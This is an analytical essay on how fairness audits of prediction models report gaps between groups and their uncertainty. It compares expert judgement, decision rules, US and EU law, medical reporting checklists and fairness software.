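In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that standards of evidence involve values. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

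Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can't know every use that people will make of a result, so they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences. Petersen and colleagues similarly describe inference as a purely statistical task and say that decisions depend on subjective choices about outcomes, which leaves the auditor to report intervals and the expert to supply the value judgments.

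This division is useful but never complete, because the auditor makes value judgements before the expert sees anything. In the Catalan recidivism study, Petersen and colleagues left out every group with fewer than 100 test cases. This was statistically sensible, but it meant no expert could decide whether a possible gap in a smaller group was worth investigating. The auditor also chooses the metrics and how to divide people into groups. The expert can question these choices only if the auditor reports and explains them.

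Duong and Conrad (2024), in *(Un)certainty of (Un)fairness*, put value judgments into a formula that ranks decision-makers, human or automated, by the size of the gap and the uncertainty about it. They prefer a certainly fair decision-maker to an apparently fair one, and an apparently unfair one to a certainly unfair one. In their example, two companies accept every applicant from one group and reject every equally qualified applicant from another, but one company had far fewer applicants. Duong and Conrad judge that company less harshly because its decisions could be due to chance.

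These preferences matter, although Duong and Conrad call them trivial. Ranking the company with little data higher makes sense for someone who wants to avoid false accusations. A regulator who wants to protect applicants might treat the two companies alike until the one with little data provides more evidence, because otherwise a company with a bad record would benefit from having less data. Duong and Conrad's approach at least makes the preference explicit, so others can reject it.

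### The authority of the domain expert

If a report goes to one expert, the verdict depends on who that expert is, because experts disagree. In the dispute over London's facial recognition cameras, the police and Pete Fussey drew opposite conclusions from the same seven false matches.

The 2023 proposal also relies on an independent expert, who may not exist in practice. The expert may work for the developer, or for an organisation that has already paid for the model. An employee who finds a serious gap may delay a launch, and the people affected by a missed gap usually have no say in that employee's career. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Michael Madaio and colleagues interviewed and held workshops with 33 AI practitioners at three technology companies. Practitioners had trouble choosing metrics and groups, and often had little contact with domain experts or the people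 the systems affect. Business pressures led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, note that the teams also got stuck on how much data they needed before acting.

Even an honest expert can change the standard after seeing the results. If the interval for the gap is 3 to 17 points, the model is unacceptable with a margin of 2 points and acceptable with a margin of 20.

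The best safeguard is to write down the margin before the audit, along with the metric, the groups, the required certainty and the reasons for each. If the expert later changes any of these, the report should give both versions and explain the change. A developer can still choose a lax margin at the start, but outsiders can see and criticise it. Writing the margin down early also forces the expert to think about the consequences before knowing which answer would be convenient.

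Publishing the interval for the gap also lets readers apply their own margin. Fan and Wang point out that separating the evidence from the standard shows people what they disagree about. Two experts who accept the interval of 3 to 17 but use different margins know that their dispute is about how much harm to tolerate, and that more data may not settle it.

Expertise doesn't give someone the right to speak for the people affected. A radiologist knows what a late diagnosis does to a patient, but the patient is the one who risks being diagnosed late because the model works badly for their group. Affected people could help set the margin. In Verheyden and colleagues' experiment, job seekers showed no clear disadvantage compared with HR employees, so lack of professional experience is a weak reason to exclude them. But neither group scored well on the test of understanding, so both would need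 to have the metrics explained first.

Courts are probably the strongest example of leaving such decisions to human judgement. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examine European Union law on indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. They find that European courts have not settled on one test or threshold. Judges decide case by case whom to compare and how large a disparity must be to count, so a developer can't build the legal standard into software.

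This supports the third premise, but Wachter and colleagues don't conclude that auditors should leave out derived statistics. They propose a standard one as a starting point, so that everyone has the same summary and a judge decides what it means. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, within categories such as job type if necessary. In the hospital example, group A makes up 19% of the patients the model didn't select and 13% of those it did.

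A judge also has authority that a hospital's expert lacks, because judges hear both sides, give public reasons and can be overruled on appeal. A company can imitate some of this by asking someone outside the project to argue against the expert's decision and by giving affected people a way to challenge it. Without such a procedure, leaving the decision to a domain expert may in practice leave it to the developer.

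### A formal rule for acting on a gap

In August 2026, Fan and Wang published a rule for deciding what to do about a measured gap. It recommends one of four actions: fix the model, monitor it, collect more data, or do nothing. The recommendation depends on the observed gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a chosen threshold, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of people with the outcome in the smaller group. The stakes and costs in each setting determine how much evidence the rule requires.

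Under the rule, a large gap with a narrow interval and enough people leads to a fix. If a similar gap comes from a very small group, the recommendation is to collect more data. As with an "undecided" result in an equivalence test, a lack of evidence isn't taken to mean that no problem exists.

In simulations, Fan and Wang compared their rule with simpler ones and gave each mistake a cost:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
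|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the observed gap | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Use statistical precision only | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Always fix the model | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Fan and Wang's rule | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

Their rule's average cost was 19.2% lower than that of acting on the observed gap. Both kinds of mistake fell by much more than that, so other costs, probably data collection and monitoring, must make up much of the total. The precision-only rule cost even more than always fixing the model, mainly because it missed so much bias. The error rates are a little puzzling, since a rule that always fixes the model shouldn't miss any bias.

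Fan and Wang then tried a calibrated version in five new simulated settings. Its loss was within 2% of the lowest achievable in four of them, but 54.5% above it in the fifth, where real bias was rare, because the method delayed action too long while evidence accumulated. It still did better than acting on the observed gap.

Acting on the observed gap would have meant fixing the model in 32 of 38 audits of public datasets. Under the new rule, eight of those 32 called for a fix, 20 for more data and four for monitoring. This may avoid a lot of wasted work, but each delay leaves a possibly unfair model in use. Small groups would wait longest, since the rule is to collect more data when a group has few people with the outcome. Fan and Wang accept that rare but serious harms may call for precautionary action before the usual evidence is available.

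No dataset records whether a gap should have led to action, so Fan and Wang test whether the recommendation is stable instead. They draw many new samples from the test data, leave the model unchanged, and check how often the recommendation stays the same. They consider a stable recommendation better supported, but state that stability doesn't make it morally or legally correct.

Suppose an audit is so large that the interval for a ten-point gap runs from 9 to 11 points. A rule that recommends a fix when the gap exceeds 5 points will do so in almost every new sample, while a rule with a threshold of 15 points will almost never do so. Both recommendations are stable, but they can't both be right. Someone still has to choose the threshold and decide how much worse it is to miss a real bias than to raise a false alarm.

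## What laws, guidelines and software ask auditors to report

In practice, a law, a journal or a software package often decides what an auditor reports. US agencies have applied the four-fifths rule to hiring since 1978, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job candidates. The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of high-risk AI systems. In medicine, TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers on prediction models, and CONSORT is a checklist for papers on clinical trials. They ask for different numbers:

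| | Group values | Difference or ratio | Confidence interval | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Employers keep records | Ratio | No | In some cases |
| Local Law 144 | Yes | Ratio | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | No | For each group | No |
| CONSORT | Yes | Yes | For the difference or ratio | No |

TRIPOD+AI comes closest to the format that Petersen and colleagues proposed, and CONSORT comes closest to the opposing advice. A requirement shows what its drafters wanted readers to see, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of the five formats leads to better decisions.

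### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whatever the employer intended (EEOC, 2024). Employers must also keep records by sex, race and ethnic group, so values for each group exist, but agencies generally use the ratio to decide whether a gap needs attention.

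Suppose the hospital's counts were job applicants, with 12 of 40 hired from group A and 80 of 200 from group B. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.75, which is below the limit. One more hire from group A would have raised the ratio to 0.81, and the employer would have passed. If the true rate were 40% in both groups, the lower observed rate would still be less than four fifths of the higher one about 30% of the time with groups of this size.

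Under the guidelines, a gap beyond the four-fifths limit may not count as adverse impact if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, and agencies can look at data from a longer period or from similar employers. A gap within the limit may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The guidelines don't name a test or a significance level, and they don't call for a confidence interval.

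The guidelines also let agencies infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep records, if the employer employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest. A test for a zero gap gives employers an incentive to collect little data, and this rule reduces that incentive.

### Significance tests in court

US courts often express a gap in "standard deviations", meaning the gap divided by its standard error. The gap in the hospital's counts is about 1.2 standard deviations. The Supreme Court has suggested that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of more than two or three.

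The test and the four-fifths rule can give opposite answers, as they did in a dispute over the Boston police department's drug-testing programme. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, decided by the First Circuit (Kayatta, 2014), ten Black plaintiffs, including seven officers the department had fired, challenged the programme after testing positive for cocaine. According to a later First Circuit opinion, over 99% of the white people tested and over 98% of the Black people tested had negative results. The ratio of these pass rates is about 0.99, so the programme easily met the four-fifths rule, though a ratio of failure rates would have been very different. But Quimbee's *Jones v. City of Boston*, a summary for law students, gives the gap as 7.148 standard deviations. The probability of a gap that large by chance is about one in a trillion.

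The trial court relied on the EEOC's four-fifths rule of thumb and found the one-point gap too small to matter. The appeals court disagreed and held that the rule did not control the case. Maatman and Riley (2014), two employment lawyers, explain that the appeals court found no other mathematical measure of practical significance in any statute, regulation or precedent. It was willing to do without one, partly because a small gap is usually statistically significant only in a large sample, so a significance test would keep many trivial gaps out of court. An employer can also defend a practice by showing that it is job-related.

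The first reason is weak for large employers. If 1% of one group and 2% of another fail a test, the gap is statistically significant with about 1,100 people per group. But it's hard to call the gap in Boston trivial, since nine of the ten plaintiffs lost a job or a job offer. In 1993, another appeals court had dismissed a gap of 4.5 percentage points as trivial. Without an agreed decision margin, the outcome can depend on which court hears the case.

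An interval for the gap would have helped with both questions. A one-point gap at 7.148 standard deviations has a standard error of about 0.14 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.3 points. A judge could see that the gap was small but almost certainly real, and could consider what a false accusation of drug use does to someone's career.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how employers should assess adverse impact when they use AI to select people. The agency took it down in January 2025, soon after the change of administration. The 1978 guidelines stayed in force, and National Law Review (2026) notes that they define "selection procedure" broadly enough to include AI screening tools.

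In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office argues that the guidelines hold employers liable for unequal results alone, which pushes them to make decisions based on race. On its reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, unequal results matter only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. The opinion doesn't discuss the four-fifths ratio, and it still allows statistics as one piece of evidence about intent.

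One of its arguments is that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. Statisticians make the same point about tests for a zero gap. This is a good argument against punishing every gap, however small, but the four-fifths rule already allows a margin, though a crude one.

The opinion also puts more weight on comparing practices, because a person who sues must prove that another practice would serve the employer equally well and cause less disparate impact. The evidence for this would be how much the gap between groups differs under the two practices, often measured on the same applicants. Readers can't work out the uncertainty of that difference from separate group rates and their intervals, just as they can't when comparing a model before and after an update.

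In July 2026 the EEOC announced plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but it calls such dates aspirational. By October the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations.

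Rescinding the guidelines wouldn't change Title VII, so workers and state agencies could still bring cases over unequal results. In a reply to the Justice Department, summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders call these protections "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers. They also fear that the opinion will encourage employers to use AI screening tools without checking them against the job's requirements.

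A separate EEOC proposal may matter more to auditors because it would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such records, an auditor can't report group rates, the gap between them or confidence intervals for either.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Employers in New York City who use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before they use it, and must publish a summary. The summary gives each category's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. Tomar (2025), in *Feature-Wise Mixing for Mitigating Contextual Bias in Predictive Supervised Learning*, notes that the categories include combinations of sex with race and ethnicity, and that employers must also publish the number of people whose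 category is unknown.

The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no interval or test. Its rules let an auditor use test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but they don't define that phrase. For the counts in the hiring example, the published ratio would be 0.75. A reader who saw only the required numbers would have to calculate the 95% interval, which is 0.45 to 1.24 by the usual formula. The data are therefore consistent with both a severe disadvantage for group A and a modest advantage.

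Because the summary table required by the law gives the number of people and the rate in each category, readers can calculate a confidence interval for each group and, for groups with no members in common, an interval for the difference between their rates. This makes the table more useful than a list of rates without counts.

Some tools score candidates but don't select any. For these tools, the auditor reports the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. Half of all candidates are above the median by definition, so with two groups, one group's rate can rise only if the other's falls. If two groups of 500 have the same distribution of scores, each rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 2.2, which makes the interval for each group too wide. The ordinary formula for the gap between the groups' rates gives 3.2 points, which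 is correct because the perfect negative correlation between the rates offsets their smaller standard errors.

The rules also let auditors leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. That share is a poor guide to how precisely the category's rate can be estimated. In an audit of 20,000 applicants, a category just below the limit has almost 400 people, enough to estimate a rate to within about five percentage points. In an audit of 500, a category of ten people makes up 2% of the data and stays in the ratios.

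Few employers seem to publish audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

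### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The provider's technical documentation must give the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. The instructions that come with the system must also describe its performance for such groups "when appropriate".

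These provisions require only a value for each group. The Act doesn't name a metric for comparing groups or require a confidence interval, a gap between groups or a statistical test. A provider could apparently comply with a table of accuracies that doesn't show how many people were in each group.

As Ceross and Zhu point out, the Act also requires providers to manage risks, including risks to fundamental rights, throughout a system's life and to monitor the system after sale. A provider who updates a model may therefore have to judge whether the update widened or narrowed a gap between groups, but the Act gives no statistical guidance for this.

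Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and EU lawmakers have since backed postponing the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Medical reporting guidelines

Uncertainty gets much more attention in medical guidelines. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of AI-enabled medical devices to report performance for relevant patient groups, for example by sex, age, race and ethnicity, with measures of uncertainty such as confidence intervals.

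TRIPOD+AI, which an international group led by Gary Collins published in 2024, is close to a formal version of the 2023 proposal. It asks researchers to report a model's performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and suggests plots. It doesn't ask for an interval for the difference in performance between subgroups. A researcher could follow both TRIPOD+AI and the recommendations of Petersen and colleagues with almost no conflict.

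CONSORT takes a different approach. For each outcome of a trial, researchers should report the result in each arm, plus the estimated effect of the treatment and its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT also recommends giving both an absolute and a relative effect. In this style, the hospital's audit would fit in one row:

| | Group A | Group B | A minus B (95% interval) | A divided by B (95% interval) |
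|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12 of 40 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | −10 points (−24 to 7) | 0.75 (0.45 to 1.24) |

"CONSORT 2010 Explanation and Elaboration" describes it as a common error to report a separate confidence interval for each trial arm when readers need one for the treatment effect. The 2023 format is very close to this practice.

CONSORT is a good precedent for reporting group values and the contrast together, because trials also compare groups and their readers also need to judge the size of a difference and its uncertainty. But it doesn't show that audits can omit per-group intervals. Trials are mainly about the contrast, whereas auditors often also need to judge whether a model works well enough for a particular group, and they can use that group's own interval to do so. If a cancer model finds between 36% and 80% of the cases in group A, a doctor needs to know that even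 if the model does just as badly for every other group.

A trial also usually has two or three arms and a main outcome that the researchers chose in advance, so it rarely has too many comparisons, unlike an audit of 41 groups.

Researchers who study fairness in medicine have paid little attention to uncertainty. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, João Matos and colleagues (2025) screened 820 records from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 62 fairness metrics from the 41 studies they included. Only 18 of the metrics were developed specifically for healthcare, and only one of those measured clinical utility, meaning whether using the model does patients more good than harm. They list quantifying uncertainty among the main gaps. Many auditors may therefore have no established interval to report, in either format, for the metric they use.

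### Fairness software

Auditors tend to report whatever their software prints. Fairlearn, a widely used Python toolkit, can produce intervals for the overall metric, for each group, and for the difference or ratio between groups. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* describes the method, which is a bootstrap of the whole dataset.

The guide warns users that overlapping intervals don't show that two groups are equal, and stresses that this matters in fairness work because people usually hope to find equality. But it advises them to look only at how wide the intervals are and whether more data is needed. This makes the software seem less useful than it is, since those users need an interval for the difference between groups.

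For that interval, though, Fairlearn by default subtracts the lowest group's value from the highest, so the difference has the upward bias that Lum and colleagues found in such statistics. With two groups, a user can avoid this bias by calculating the signed difference in each resample.

Users should also be careful with the guide's example, which has 18 people. The model selects 5 of 7 in one group and 5 of 11 in the other, and the settings produce 68% intervals:

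| | Selection rate | Interval in the guide | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.89 | 0.36 to 0.92 |
| Second group | 0.45 | 0.33 to 0.58 | 0.21 to 0.72 |

Someone who copied these settings for a real audit would publish intervals much narrower than most readers expect. The guide also suggests about 100 resamples are enough, half the already modest number that Petersen and colleagues used.

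A newer package for the language R prints something close to a CONSORT table. Smith, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *fairmetrics*, give each group's value, the difference and the ratio, with 95% intervals for the last two. Their example predicts which intensive care patients will die within 28 days. These are three of its ten metrics:

| | Women | Men | Difference (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
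|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to die | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 2.12 (1.49 to 3.04) |
| False negative rate | 0.38 | 0.62 | −0.24 (−0.39 to −0.09) | 0.61 (0.44 to 0.86) |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.04 (−0.21 to 0.13) | 0.94 (0.72 to 1.22) |

A doctor can see that the model misses 62% of the men and 38% of the women who die, and that the true gap is probably at least nine points. The precision row shows that the data can't rule out a 20-point gap. This is more informative than a verdict on significance, although Smith and colleagues do call a difference significant when its interval excludes zero. They don't adjust for testing ten metrics.

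The table has no counts or intervals for the separate groups, so readers can't easily tell how well the audit measured the model's performance for men alone. A determined reader could use the intervals for the difference and the ratio to solve for the two groups' standard errors. For the false negative rate, this gives intervals of roughly 0.27 to 0.49 for women and 0.52 to 0.72 for men. Hardly anyone will do this, or use square-and-add on a table of separate intervals, and two more columns would make both calculations unnecessary.

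Fairlearn offered confidence intervals before *fairmetrics* did, so Smith and colleagues overstate the gap their package fills when they say existing fairness software reports no measures of uncertainty. The package also only handles attributes with two groups, while *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox, handles many.

### A proposed audit disclosure standard

A later version of Tomar's paper proposes an "Audit Disclosure Standard" with nine items. Three describe what the auditor compared, three help readers tell a real effect from noise or missing data, and three cover who is harmed. The last three are the lowest accuracy in any group, which group has it, and the gaps between combined groups such as older women.

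The proposal comes from experiments on four prediction tasks with US census data, in each of which an auditor picked the best of several methods for making a model fairer. When Tomar kept everyone's group labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of records, the auditor's choice changed in 53.8% of cases. When some labels were missing, the choice changed in 37.3% of cases, so that figure alone is not strong evidence that missing labels make audits unreliable. The standard therefore asks auditors to report how much their results vary between reruns with different seeds.

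The identity of the group with the lowest accuracy also changed in 73.4% of the cases that Tomar measured, compared with a baseline of 58.4% from the same audit. Readers learn little from being told which group is worst off unless they also know how often that answer would change.

Tomar gives confidence intervals for many of these results, but none of the nine items includes an interval for a group or a gap. Rerunning an audit shows how stable the procedure is, but it doesn't replace an interval when the model is fixed and the uncertainty comes from having tested only 40 people. Small groups also distort extremes, such as the lowest accuracy in any group. An auditor could complete all nine items for the hospital's model, and readers still couldn't tell whether the ten-point gap was noise.

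Tomar argues that the standard takes little work to follow, since it needs one extra run and no new demographic data. Adding the number of people in each group and an interval for each main comparison would take even less. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with the regulators and procurement staff it is meant for.
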